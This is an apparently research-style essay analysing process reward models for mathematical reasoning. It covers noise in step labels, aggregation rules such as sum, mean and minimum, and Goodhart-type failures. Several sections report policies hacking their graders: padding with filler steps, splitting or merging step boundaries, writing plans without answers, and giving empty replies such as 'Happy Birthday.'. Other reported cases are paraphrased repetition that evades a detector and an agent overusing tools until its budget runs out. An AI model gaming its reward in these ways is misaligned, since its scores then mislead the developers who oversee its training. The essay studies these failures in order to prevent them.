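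The vote removed more than half of the disagreement. But if each check had been wrong 24 per cent of the time, independently of the others, a majority of sixteen would have been wrong on a little over 1 per cent of steps, whereas the actual figure was 11 per cent. Some of the difference may be due to mistakes by the annotators, who were also the paper's authors. The rest is error that the sixteen checks share because they come from the same model. If the model misjudges a step 60 per cent of the time, voting raises the error rate on that step to nearly 80 per cent.

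The cleaner labels also produced better graders. On ProcessBench, a PRM trained on single checks scored 63.9, and one trained on step-by-step votes scored 67.5. A third PRM, trained on one check that agreed with the majority vote on whether the whole solution was right, scored 66.6. Repeating a judgement about the whole solution therefore gave three quarters of the improvement, which fits the point that the number of judgements matters more than whether they are about steps.

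### When every step must pass

Accepting only solutions in which every step passes makes sense if one bad step ruins a solution, but this rule accumulates grading noise that averaging the step scores would cancel. Suppose a grader wrongly fails 5 per cent of sound steps and its errors are independent. A sound ten-step solution then passes with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, so the rule rejects about 40 per cent of sound ten-step solutions.

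Multiplying step scores, as in *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025), has a similar effect without an explicit threshold. Ten sound steps scored 0.95 each get a reward of about 0.6, and so do two steps scored 0.77 each, even though a score of 0.77 indicates real doubt about a step.

The every-step rule improves on a single grade for the whole solution only if the grader finds errors more reliably by looking at one step at a time. Suppose half of all solutions are sound, and each flawed solution has one bad step and nine sound ones. If the grader misses a bad step 20 per cent of the time and rejects a sound step 5 per cent of the time, a flawed solution passes with probability 0.2 × 0.95⁹, or 0.13, and 83 per cent of accepted solutions are sound. A single grade with the same error rates also gives 83 per cent, and it keeps far more of the sound solutions.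 The nine additional chances of a false alarm under the every-step rule remove sound and flawed solutions at the same rate, so they don't change the share of accepted solutions that are sound. If grading step by step reduces misses from 20 to 5 per cent, that share rises to 95 per cent.

In best-of-n, rejecting good solutions mainly means that more samples are needed. It does more harm in reinforcement learning, because the policy receives a low reward for sound work, and more often for long solutions than for short ones. With the same grader, the rule rejects 23 per cent of sound five-step solutions and 64 per cent of sound twenty-step solutions. Taking a majority of three independent grades per step would cut the false alarms to 0.7 per cent per step and the rejections of sound ten-step solutions to 7 per cent. Correlation between a grader's errors keeps them from averaging out in a mean,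 but here it reduces false rejections. If the false alarms always occur on all ten steps of a solution together, the rule rejects only 5 per cent of sound solutions.

### What an exact answer check leaves to improve

The calculations so far assume that the single grade for a whole solution is noisy, but in mathematics it often isn't. Final answers in GSM8K, a dataset of grade-school word problems, are whole numbers, so a program can check them against the answer key. If the goal is a right answer, the noise variance is close to zero, the shrinkage factor is close to 1, and a step grader can only add noise. If the goal includes sound reasoning, the check does make errors, but repeating it gives the same verdict, so the developer needs information about the steps. Uesato and colleagues similarly recommend outcome feedback where a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and process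 feedback elsewhere.

An exact check also needs an answer key, which nobody has for a new problem. A developer who wants to pick the best of many attempts at a new problem therefore has to rely on a learned grader, which is noisy whether it was trained on outcomes or on steps. The two papers that made the case for step-level rewards both tested this situation.

Uesato and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K. They measured final-answer error on the test problems, and they also measured trace error, which is the share of solutions with the right answer that have at least one bad step. To measure trace error, two raters checked 200 solutions from each system. Their fairest comparison keeps the policy fixed, using a model trained to imitate human-written solutions, and changes only how the system picks from 96 attempts.

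| Method of choosing | Trace error (%) | Final-answer error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 11.4 | 22.3 |
| Outcome reward model | 4.4 | 14.8 |
| Process reward model | 3.5 | 14.1 |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from using a learned grader of either type. With 200 solutions, a trace error near 4 per cent has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the difference between the two graders could easily be due to chance. The PRM also started from the trained ORM, because there were too few step labels to train it from scratch, which may have made the two graders more alike.

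The ORM did so well because it had learned something close to step grading. Its predictions matched human step labels on 85 per cent of steps and outcome labels on only 77 per cent, even though it was trained on outcome labels. An outcome label is a very noisy label for validity because it marks every step of a failed solution as wrong, including the sound steps before the mistake. But sound steps turn up more often in successful solutions, so training on many examples averages the noise away. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the model also found it easier to recognise a correct step than to work out the answer. They warn that the result may be special to mathematics, where bad reasoning rarely leads to a right answer.

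The training experiments complicate the claim that an exact check leaves nothing to improve, because training with the noisy ORM led to fewer errors than training with the exact check, even on final answers. Uesato and colleagues started from a model that had seen only a few worked examples and trained one policy on solutions that passed the exact check and another on solutions that the ORM selected. With ORM selection at test time for both, the first policy had a final-answer error of 16.6 per cent and a trace error of 12.4 per cent, and the second had 13.8 and 5.5 per cent.

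The contradiction goes away once the developer's goal is stated precisely as success on new problems. The exact check measures without noise whether an attempt at a training problem reached the right answer, but a right answer reached by bad reasoning is weak evidence of success on new problems. Uesato and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that the learned graders favour solutions that are right for the right reason. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the grader, because the ORM version also selected more strictly. It trained only on the highest-scoring of 96 solutions, while the exact-check version trained on every correct one.

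*ScalePRM* found a similar pattern with a newer model. A policy trained with a PRM that writes a rationale for each step averaged 47.4 per cent on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.9 for a policy trained with exact answer checks. A policy trained with a PRM that gave step verdicts without rationales averaged 44.1, no real improvement over exact answer checks. The advantage therefore seems to come more from the written rationales than from the step verdicts. Two of the benchmarks have only 30 problems each, so solving one more problem raises the score on either by more than three points.

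A verdict on a whole solution is also a noisy grade of its individual steps, since they all receive the same reward. *ScalePRM* cancelled the reward signal for steps that the PRM marked correct in a failed solution or incorrect in a successful one. Average accuracy on three benchmarks rose from 41.1 to 44.0 per cent. This is perhaps the most direct evidence that step grades reduce noise in training, although the method also needed a safeguard to stop policies from padding their solutions with steps.

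Lightman and colleagues also tested selection from 1,860 attempts per problem on 500 harder problems from the MATH dataset of competition mathematics. Selecting with the PRM gave a right answer 78.2 per cent of the time, compared with 72.4 per cent for the ORM and 69.6 per cent for a majority vote. The PRM's lead grew with the number of attempts. The normal model also predicts a growing lead. In the example with sixteen independent step errors, the lead over a single grade rises from 0.69 at best-of-10 to 1.45 at best-of-1000. But the lead would also grow if the ORM had a systematic weakness that selecting from more attempts exposed, so the trend alone doesn't show that noise was the cause.

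The PRM and the ORM had also been trained on different sets of solutions. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment in which the large PRM replaced the human labellers and all the small graders were trained on the same solutions. Step labels still produced better graders than outcome labels. Outcome labels based on the large PRM's assessment of the whole solution worked better than those based on checking the final answer, because that check passes solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. This supports the reading of Uesato and colleagues' training result, and in this experiment the graders selected solutions under equal conditions.

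Later papers mostly accept these results but raise other objections. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) credits both papers with showing that PRMs are more reliable than ORMs, but objects that a learned step grader is opaque and can be gamed, problems that exact checks had removed. *VeriGate* (2026) says PRMs make it easier to tell which steps deserve credit, but warns that they can be biased and that their training data may not match the policy's output. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites a finding that existing PRMs typically fail on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH, the datasets of the two original studies. These are short remarks in surveys of earlier work, without new measurements. None of the objections is about noise, and averaging more grades would not address them.

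### Noise in Monte Carlo labels

Human labels are rare in current PRM training, so the noise in Monte Carlo labels matters more. *MM-PRM* (2025) credits automatic labels of this kind with more stable annotation, which is easy to justify for one of the two definitions of a good step. If a completer succeeds from a given step with probability p, the share of successes among k completions has variance p(1 − p)/k. At p = 0.5, the standard deviation is 18 percentage points with eight completions and 6 points with 64. Each completion is drawn independently, so the errors average out with more compute.

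If the goal is valid reasoning, more completions can make the labels worse. Suppose a step gets a good label when at least one completion succeeds. If the completer recovers from an invalid step 20 per cent of the time, the step gets a good label with probability 1 − 0.8⁸, or 83 per cent, with eight completions and 97 per cent with sixteen. If the completer succeeds only 5 per cent of the time from a valid step on a hard problem, going from eight completions to sixteen lowers the chance of a bad label from 66 per cent to 44. More completions therefore correct some labels on valid steps in hard problems, but also give good labels to more invalid steps that the completer can recover from.

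These errors are also correlated within a solution. If a problem is too hard for the completer, all the sound steps tend to get low estimates, and if the completer knows the answer some other way, all the flawed steps get high estimates. In the notation above, the completer's ability on the problem is part of H, and averaging over the steps does not remove it.

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* suggests that wrong Monte Carlo labels are common. The researchers kept only solutions where the Monte Carlo labels and a language model judge agreed on the location of the error, which left about 40 per cent of the data. The judge makes mistakes too, so the discarded 60 per cent cannot all be counted as Monte Carlo errors. But a PRM trained on the remaining data located errors much better than one trained on all of the Monte Carlo labels, which is hard to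 explain unless many of the discarded labels were wrong.

The comparison of published PRMs in *ScalePRM* supports the same conclusion. On ProcessBench, the PRM from *Math-Shepherd*, which uses Monte Carlo labels, scores 31.5, and a PRM trained on the human labels of Lightman and colleagues scores 56.5. The two PRMs started from different base models, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the labels.

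### Errors too large to average

The shrinkage formula depends on the normal distribution, under which very large errors are so rare that a very high score also requires high quality. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyzes the case where the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error above x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x.

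Suppose a solution's score is its quality plus an independent error, and the developer keeps only solutions that score above a threshold. If the error is heavy-tailed and the tail of the quality distribution is sufficiently lighter, raising the threshold without limit brings the expected quality of the selected solutions back down to the average of all solutions, because a huge score is nearly always the result of a single enormous error. If the error has a light enough tail and quality has no upper limit, expected quality instead rises indefinitely, because a huge score usually combines a good solution with a lucky grade.

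In a variant of the earlier example, the grader still gives sixteen independent step grades but malfunctions on one solution in 1,000, adding a random amount between 50 and 5,000 to that solution's score. Expected quality is 1.36 for best-of-10 and 2.03 for best-of-100. At best-of-1,000, the sample has a 63 per cent chance of containing at least one malfunction, and expected quality drops to about 1.07. At best-of-10,000, expected quality is practically zero because the winner is whichever solution had the largest malfunction.

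Averaging over steps makes such errors rarer, so the developer can select harder before the failure appears, but very strong selection still produces it. Suppose the probability of a step error above x is roughly x⁻³ for large x. The mean of sixteen independent errors exceeds x mainly when one of them exceeds 16x, which has a probability of about 16 × (16x)⁻³, or x⁻³/256. Extreme means are therefore about 256 times rarer than extreme single errors, but their probability falls at the same rate as x grows.

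A penalty for moving away from the original policy does not prevent it either. Kwa and colleagues prove that, with heavy-tailed rewards, a policy can reach any average reward while staying arbitrarily close to the original in KL divergence. Such a policy almost always behaves like the original but very occasionally produces a text with an enormous score. The proof shows only that these policies exist, and Kwa and colleagues think training would more likely increase reward and KL divergence together.

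To see whether real graders have this problem, they examined two reward models that score whole responses. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used the larger one to score 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The scores looked light-tailed, apart from one ambiguous result on random tokens. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that used the best one 1 per cent of the time would gain about 0.026 in reward for a KL divergence of 13.35, which is very little reward for that much divergence. They tested the scores rather than the errors because nobody knows the true quality, but it would be unusual for heavy-tailed errors to produce light-tailed scores.

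Kwa and colleagues name bounded rewards as a way to prevent the catastrophic case. They did not test step graders, but most of these give bounded scores. A PRM that outputs probabilities scores each step between 0 and 1, so no single error can be larger than 1, and the mean, minimum and product of the scores stay within the same range. A sum gives weaker protection because it has no upper limit if the policy can add steps, and there is no protection if a developer trains on raw scores before they are converted into probabilities. An exact answer check is bounded too, so step-level rewards have no advantage over it here.

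The reassuring result for light tails also assumes that error and quality are independent, and bounding the scores does not ensure this. Kwa and colleagues say that the assumption seems to fail in practice. If a grader overrates a particular kind of flawed solution, solutions of that kind can fill the top of the ranking and be selected, even though no score is extreme.

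## Extremal failures: training beyond the range the step grader has learned

A grader is most likely to overrate kinds of solution that were rare or absent in its training data. Reinforcement learning on its scores makes those solutions more common, until the policy mostly writes text that the grader can't score reliably. Learned graders of whole solutions have this weakness too, but step grading gives the policy more ways to exploit it. The policy can also change how many steps it writes, how long each one is, and whether they contain anything. An exact answer check doesn't reward such changes by themselves.

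### How a policy leaves the grader's range

If a kind of text makes up one in a million labelled solutions, misjudging it adds almost nothing to a PRM's training loss, so the PRM's score for it is close to arbitrary. This does little harm while the policy writes such text equally rarely. But some of these arbitrary scores will be high, and training the policy on the PRM's scores makes it write the high-scoring text more often.

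A penalty for moving away from the original policy slows this down. If the penalty is λ times the KL divergence, the policy that best balances the score R against the penalty writes each text y with probability

π_new(y) ∝ π_old(y) · exp(R(y)/λ)

Suppose the original policy writes a piece of filler a million times less often than a real solution. The two become equally likely when the filler's score exceeds the solution's by λ × ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8λ. The penalty therefore discourages rare text, but a large enough lead in score outweighs it. Best-of-n limits rare text more firmly, because the chance of finding this filler even once among 1,024 samples is about 0.1 per cent. A grader can therefore do well at selection and still fail in training.

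Even changes that were not chosen to raise the score reduce a grader's accuracy. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment in which a reward model was 72.3 per cent accurate on familiar responses and 65.69 per cent accurate after researchers replaced some of the words with random ones. They also note that Llama models tend to write fewer and more structured steps than Qwen models, so a grader trained on one family's solutions may misjudge the other's. The measured drop is modest, but training could reduce accuracy further because it favours changes that raise the score.

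The rise and fall that Gao and colleagues found in 2022, with reward models that score whole responses, followed simple curves. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy, the true score was:

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Here α sets the early gain and β sets how fast that gain shrinks. Under reinforcement learning, the true score peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and then falls. The β term represents the loss that Gao and colleagues attribute mainly to extremal failure, and β shrank smoothly as they enlarged the reward model. They chose the form of the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it still fit the data up to n = 60,000. A KL penalty had the same effect on the true score as stopping early.

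Direct alignment algorithms train the policy on preference data without a separate reward model, but they still have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the same reinforcement learning curve to them, using GPT-4's judgments in place of the true score. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length when they extrapolated. Correcting for length did not stop the decline and may have made it worse, which suggests that length was only one of the features involved.

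### Ten filler steps against six real ones

Suppose a policy can write a real solution in six steps, and a PRM scores the steps 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3. The scores fall because the later steps are harder to judge. The policy can also repeatedly restate the problem in different words, and the PRM gives each restatement 0.9 because nothing in it is false.

| Aggregation rule | Real solution | 1 filler step | 10 filler steps | 20 filler steps |
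|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 4.2 | 0.9 | 9.0 | 18.0 |
| Mean | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Minimum | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Ten filler steps beat the real solution under every rule, but their lead grows with each added step only under the sum. If the filler is a million times rarer than the real solution, the formula above makes the two equally likely at a penalty weight of 0.35 under the sum, 0.043 under the minimum and 0.014 under the mean. If twenty steps of filler are just as rare, that weight rises to 1.0 under the sum and stays the same under the other two rules. The rules have different scales, so a developer would not use the same penalty for all of them, but rescaling would not stop the sum from growing with each added step.

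A better grader would not fully fix the sum either. If the PRM learned to give filler only 0.1 per step, the mean and the minimum would both rank the real solution first, but 43 filler steps would still score higher under the sum.

The mean and the minimum can instead favor outputs that are too short. Both give a single filler step 0.9, more than they give the real solution, while the sum gives it far less. The product, which Lightman and colleagues used for selection, favors short outputs even more strongly. It gives one filler step 0.9, ten filler steps 0.35, and the real solution 0.08. Training on the sum therefore rewards a policy for writing too much, while under the other rules a policy may score highest by writing almost nothing.

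Liu and colleagues describe two repairs for padding with correct but unnecessary steps. The Clip mechanism caps high step rewards so that they cannot accumulate. The Delta mechanism rewards the difference between neighbouring step scores. In the sum of these differences, all scores except the first and last cancel, so an extra step with the same score as its neighbours earns nothing. Both repairs address the number of steps but do not correct the PRM's mistaken score of 0.9.

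### One PRM in selection and in training

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, tested how much the aggregation rule matters. They trained a PRM on the human labels of Lightman and colleagues, and it was good by the usual standards, with an average F1 score of 57.5 on ProcessBench. To test selection, they used 1,024 answers per question from a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. On MATH, a single answer was right 42.4 per cent of the time, the most common answer 57.4 per cent, and the PRM's choice 62.6 per cent.

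The same PRM then served as the only reward for training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 8,000 competition problems. With the usual sum of step scores, the run collapsed at training step 25. By training step 80, the model averaged about 30 per cent on five mathematics benchmarks, down from 39.5 per cent before the run.

Their method, called PURE, replaces the sum with the minimum. Every step up to and including the worst one is credited with the worst step's score, and later steps get nothing. In practice, they multiply each step score r by a weight and then add up as usual:

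weight of step i = exp(−r_i/T) / Σ_j exp(−r_j/T), with T = 0.1

In the filler example, the real solution's worst step gets 93 per cent of the weight, and the total is 0.33, close to the minimum of 0.3. Ten filler steps total 0.9, the same as a single filler step.

With this change, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps, and the policy averaged 49.3 per cent, slightly above the 48.3 per cent of a policy trained with exact answer checks. At step 270 the policy began to hack the reward. The PRM's scores rose while the share of correct answers, which the researchers recorded but did not train on, fell sharply. They saw this in every run that relied on the PRM alone.

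Because both rules used the same PRM, the comparison between them is strong evidence that summing was the main cause of the early collapse. Cheng and colleagues report the best saved version of each policy, so the score of 49.3 leaves out whatever happened after the hacking began. A developer with no answer key would have to find the right moment to stop without seeing accuracy fall. The penalty, with a weight of 0.001, was also too weak to help. By the formula above, a lead of 0.014 would be enough to make the million-to-one filler as likely as a real solution.

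Step-level rewards added an extremal failure here compared with the exact answer check, which trained stably. Stronger updates are unlikely to explain this, because the PRM-only run had half the learning rate. Step-level rewards would probably compare less badly with a learned grader of whole solutions, since Gao and colleagues found the same rise and fall with such graders. In that comparison, step grading moves the failure to features such as the number of steps, and summing the step rewards makes it much worse.

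### Three ways the policies hacked the PRM

In the first pattern, the policy plans but never solves the problem. Asked for the value of a trigonometric expression, it wrote seven steps that suggested identities to try and said to add up the results, but it never calculated a number. Cheng and colleagues traced this to summing the step scores, using the example of a nine-step solution with three planning steps followed by six steps of work. Summing made the planning steps more likely and the mistaken work less likely, so the easiest way for the policy to increase its reward was to plan and then stop. Taking the minimum instead made all nine steps less likely, and the first wrong step most of all.

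This pattern fits the causal type better than the extremal type. In ordinary solutions, a good plan and a right answer both come from understanding the problem, and the policy has learned to produce the plan without the rest. The pattern looks extremal because solutions made only of plans are rare in ordinary samples, but fresh labels would not repair it, since a person who judges each planning step for validity would pass these solutions too.

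In the second pattern, the policy writes a solution as one enormous step. The PRM's developers split solutions into steps at blank lines, and the policy stopped writing blank lines. The baseline caused this. It is an average that training subtracts from the reward so that only better-than-usual attempts gain probability. One version subtracted the average reward per step once for every step. If two solutions each earn 0.6 in total and the baseline is 0.1 per step, a six-step solution ends up with 0 and a one-step solution with 0.5. This failure is causal, since the policy can earn more for the same reasoning by changing only the step boundaries. Cheng and colleagues removed the bias by calculating the baseline over tokens, the small units of text that a model writes, and dividing by the maximum length.

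The third pattern is a reply with no reasoning, such as "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or an empty reply. It was the most common pattern in PRM-only training, which eventually ended in it. The table also predicts this pattern for the minimum, under which one harmless sentence scores higher than a real solution with a weak step.

The empty reply is the clearest extremal failure of the three. Labelled solutions to mathematics problems seldom look like "Happy Birthday.", so the PRM had little basis for scoring that reply. Cheng and colleagues call the failure inevitable for this kind of PRM, because it scores a step from the question and the steps so far, without information about whether more steps will follow. That claim is too strong for "Happy Birthday.", which fresh labels could train the PRM to reject, but it is right for a sentence like "Let us look at the problem carefully." The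 PRM receives the same text whether that sentence opens a real solution, where it is harmless, or is the complete reply, where it is worthless.

A simple check that the reply contains a final answer would block both kinds of empty reply. The policy could then learn to add an arbitrary answer, so the obvious next step is to check whether the answer is right.

### Adding true answers

Cheng and colleagues gave the trainer the correct answers to about 800 of the 8,000 problems, chosen at random. A right answer on those problems earned an additional reward of 1, and the PRM scored the steps on all 8,000. With both rewards, training on Qwen2.5-Math-7B was as stable as with answer checks alone, and the average score was higher, at 53.3 per cent compared with 48.3.

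Most of that five-point lead comes from one benchmark, AMC23, where the mixed policy scored 82.5 per cent and the policy trained on answer checks scored 60.0. PURE's AMC23 scores are all multiples of 2.5, which implies that the benchmark has 40 problems and that the two policies differ by nine. The table shows the averages with and without AMC23 for all three trained models.

| Starting model | Answer checks only, all five | Mixed, all five | Answer checks only, without AMC23 | Mixed, without AMC23 |
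|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.8 | 47.6 | 41.0 | 44.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 48.3 | 53.3 | 45.3 | 46.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 40.6 | 43.3 | 37.0 | 40.4 |

The lead nearly disappears for the model with the headline result but stays above three points for the other two, so the benefit does not depend on AMC23 alone. The safest conclusion is that the mixed reward did at least as well as answer checks while using a tenth of the answers. Its improvement over the PRM alone is harder to measure. The paper gives the same five Qwen2.5-7B scores for both PRM-only training and a mixed run in the appendix, so one of the labels may be wrong.

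A mixed run, which also checked final answers against the true ones, still collapsed at step 25 when the step scores were summed. Using the minimum step score instead was not safe at every weight either. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the PRM's scores, training on Qwen2.5-7B collapsed at step 365. Until step 360, long and repetitive solutions had always been wrong. At step 361 some of them began to reach the right answer, the answer check rewarded them, and within five updates the policy was repeating itself endlessly.

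The PRM did not prevent the collapse either, because its training data did not include endless repetition. The researchers tried using a program that looks for repeated strings to give repetitive solutions no reward. The policy then began repeating the same content in different words, which the program could not detect.

Other methods use the answer as a gate. Liu and colleagues' Posterior-GRPO, a method for writing code, adds a process reward only if the program passes its tests. PAPO uses step scores only to compare correct solutions with each other. In PAPO's experiments, training on a PRM alone collapsed, and simply multiplying the process and outcome rewards gave small and inconsistent gains. A gate removes any reward for the filler in the example, because none of it reaches an answer. It still allows padding in correct solutions, and it needs an answer for every problem, so it loses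 the main advantage of PURE's mixture.

### When good steps use up the budget

A mixed reward can also fail when every attempt has an outcome score. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model to edit film trailers with software tools, which takes dozens of turns. Program checks and a Gemini model scored the finished edit. Each turn's score was the average of three verdicts from a different Gemini model. They compared outcome rewards alone with two mixtures of outcome and turn scores. One kept the weight of the turn scores at 0.5 for all 50 updates, and the other faded it to zero between updates 20 and 30.

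| Training reward | Overall score | Score on the longest task | Tool calls per attempt | Attempts that ran out of budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.284 | 0.152 | 61.4 | 1.5% |
| Outcome only | 0.413 | 0.201 | 52.2 | 0.3% |
| Turn scores at fixed weight | 0.334 | 0.239 | 165.8 | 44.1% |
| Turn scores faded out | 0.447 | 0.293 | 99.5 | 6.2% |

With a fixed weight, the turn scores kept rising while the outcome scores fell after update 30. The policy kept gathering evidence and often ran out of budget before it delivered an edit. Summing turn scores cannot explain the failure here, because Zhao and colleagues compared each turn only with the same turn in other attempts and never added scores across turns, so an action earned nothing from later turns. They suggest that looking at footage and reflecting helped at first, but that the policy later overused them.

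This is a change of regime, the second form of extremal failure that Manheim and Garrabrant describe. Looking at more footage improves an edit while there is budget to spare, but harms the edit when the looking displaces the editing.

Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart’s Law in Reinforcement Learning*, give a geometric explanation that fits this case. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation. The possible policies then form a solid with flat faces, and a reward is a direction in that space. If the proxy reward and the goal reward point less than 90 degrees apart, moving the policy in the proxy’s direction at first raises both. When the policy reaches a face, it can only move along it, which may lower the goal reward.

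As a simplified example, suppose an agent has at most 60 turns and now spends 21 looking and 21 editing. The proxy gives 2 points for each turn of looking and 1 for each turn of editing, but a turn of looking is really worth 1 point toward the goal and a turn of editing is worth 2. The fastest way to raise the proxy is to add two turns of looking for every turn of editing.

| | Looking | Editing | Proxy | Goal |
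|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 21 | 21 | 63 | 63 |
| Budget reached | 33 | 27 | 93 | 87 |
| End of training | 60 | 0 | 120 | 60 |

The proxy had the wrong weights from the start, but the mistake caused no visible harm until the limit forced a choice between looking and editing. Karwowski and colleagues simulated small environments with many pairs of proxy and goal, and found that the true reward rose and then dropped in 19.3 per cent of cases. They also derived an early-stopping rule that provably avoids the drop.

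Fading out the turn scores is a form of early stopping that applies only to the step grader. It worked well for Zhao and colleagues, most clearly on the longest task, where outcome rewards alone had helped least. On the three shorter tasks, the faded mixture and outcome rewards were about equal, with averages of 0.568 and 0.559. They tested the final version of each policy, which is stricter than picking the best version. But they chose the fading period after seeing where the fixed-weight run went wrong, and a developer with a new task would not know in advance when to start fading. The test also had only 81 tasks from six films.

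### Retraining the grader alongside the policy

The other way to keep a policy within the grader's range is to move the range. The calculation by Gao and colleagues that retraining would reduce extremal failure also gives the size of the effect. If a developer retrains the reward model k times at equal distances and α and β stay the same, the true score under reinforcement learning becomes

d(α − β log d + β log k)

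The peak then lies k times as far from the original policy and is k times as high. Gao and colleagues expected this scaling to fail beyond some value of k. PURE's collapse late in training is a reason to retrain the grader often. Its policy went from its first rewarded repetitions to collapse in five updates, so retraining the grader every hundred updates would have been far too slow.

Cheng and colleagues end by calling for PRMs that adapt continuously to the policy's output, and Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *rePIRL*, train one in this way. For every batch of problems, the policy writes several solutions, and the method compares them with solutions from an expert. The PRM's update raises the scores of the expert solutions and lowers those of the policy's failed attempts. Each failed attempt τ has the weight

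w = exp(r(τ)) / π(τ)

where r(τ) is the PRM's score and π(τ) is the probability that the policy writes τ. The correction is therefore strongest for failures that the PRM rates highly. If the policy discovered that restating the problem scores 0.9, those restatements would enter the next update as failures with a large weight. Wu and colleagues also use the average step reward instead of the total in the PRM's loss, specifically to limit reward hacking.

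They report better results than earlier PRM methods on seven mathematics and coding benchmarks, with models of 3 and 4 billion parameters. These results support using the method for training, but good accuracy at the end of a run doesn't show how reliable the PRM would be in a much longer one, since PURE's policy also had good accuracy before step 270.

Liu and colleagues list related methods, including PRIME and ARCO. PRIME updates its PRM from the outcomes of the policy's own attempts, so it needs no step labels. In ARCO, a model the same size as the policy writes criteria for each step and uses them to score it, and the two models are updated together on the policy's current output. ARCO's criteria can therefore change with the policy, unlike a fixed PRM's standards, but if both models drift in the same direction, the drift can't be detected from the two models alone.

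PRIME and *rePIRL* avoid that problem by using the final outcome to decide which attempts have failed. Their corrections can therefore cover filler, greetings and plans without an answer, but not a solution like the one to the face-mask problem, which gets the right answer through a false step and so never counts as a failure.

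## Causal failures within a solution: raising the score without improving the reasoning

People who understand a problem tend to define their quantities, calculate in a sensible order and check the result. A step grader has only the text of the solution, so it has to infer the quality of the reasoning from signs like these. The inference works as long as good reasoning produces the signs. But training can teach the policy that writes the solution to produce them without the reasoning.

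Suppose half of the original policy's solutions are sound, and a sentence that checks the result appears in 80 per cent of the sound solutions and 20 per cent of the flawed ones. A grader that passed only the solutions containing this sentence would be right 80 per cent of the time. If the policy then learns to add the sentence to every solution, the same grader passes everything and is right half the time, although the reasoning is as good as before.

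Training data may not reveal that a grader works this way. *RRM* (2024) considers a reward model that learns from pairs of responses in which people preferred the longer response 80 per cent of the time. The model can reach 80 per cent accuracy by counting tokens, and the data don't always show whether length itself affected people's choices. The usual plot of reward against quality isn't enough to identify a causal failure either, since Gao and colleagues expected causal failures to look much like regressional ones in their experiments.

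A policy that learns to adjust features such as step boundaries, length and phrasing to raise its score is manipulating the metric, in Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, even if it isn't deliberately deceiving the grader. An exact answer check ignores these features, so this is the clearest evidence for the relocation objection.

### Sixteen steps instead of four

The formula that led to longer and longer solutions in *ScalePRM* was

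reward = 0.4 · k/n + 0.6 · verdict

where n is the number of steps, k is the number that the PRM marks correct, and the verdict is 1 or 0 for the solution as a whole. A failed five-step solution with one wrong step earns 0.4 × 4/5, or 0.32. If the policy splits the four right steps into sixteen, the solution earns 0.4 × 16/17, or about 0.38. It contains the same mistake and reaches the same wrong answer. A solution in which every step is correct earns 1 however finely the policy divides it, so splitting pays only when something is wrong, or when the PRM thinks so.

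The training method can magnify a gain of 0.06, even though it is only a tenth of the 0.6 for a good verdict. *ScalePRM* uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples sixteen attempts at a problem, subtracts their average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose eight attempts solve the problem, four fail with five steps and four fail with seventeen. The rescaled rewards for the two kinds of failure differ by 0.17. If all sixteen attempts fail, eight in each way, the difference is 2, nearly twelve times as much. With the verdict alone, sixteen failures would get the same reward and provide no training signal. The step average therefore has its strongest effect on problems that the policy can't solve, where rewards may differ only because the attempts have different numbers of steps.

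The policy did learn to split steps. One problem is to find the sum of all number bases above 9 in which 17 divides 97. The policy solved it in 19 steps after 80 training updates and in 39 steps after 270. The earlier solution converts 17 from base b in a single step. The later one uses three steps: one to introduce the number, one to write it as 1 · b + 7, and one to simplify this to b + 7. Both solutions reach the right answer, 70, so the extra steps probably added little reward on this problem, and the policy may have learned to split steps from problems it failed. Of the four reward formulas in the study, this one led to the lowest test accuracy.

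The number of steps also grew under the method that cancels the reward signal for correct steps in failed solutions. The PRM performed poorly on long solutions and marked few of their steps wrong, and in a failed solution, training discourages only the steps marked wrong. If the PRM marks two steps out of twenty, training discourages a tenth of the solution. If the policy lengthens the solution to sixty steps and the PRM still marks only two, the share falls to a thirtieth, and the policy is penalized very little for failing.

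### When one step pays better than five

A third formula, taken from an earlier system called TANGO, had the opposite effect. It gives each step in a K-step solution 1/K if the step is correct and −1/K if it is wrong. A solution with five correct steps earns 0.2 per step and a solution with one correct step earns 1, so their totals are equal. Training still treats them differently because it subtracts the average step reward once per step, as one version of PURE did.

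Suppose eight attempts have five steps, eight have one, and every step is correct. The 48 steps earn 16 in total, or one third each on average. After the subtraction, training credits the start of a solution with the sum of what is left:

one step: 1 − 1/3 = 0.67

five steps: 1 − 5 × 1/3 = −0.67

All sixteen solutions are correct, so their verdicts are equal and cancel out. The step rewards then make the five-step solutions less likely, only because of where their step boundaries fall. In *ScalePRM*, the policy eventually put entire solutions inside a single pair of step markers. The PRM still attempted to divide them into several steps, but it usually marked the first piece correct, which was enough to earn the reward.

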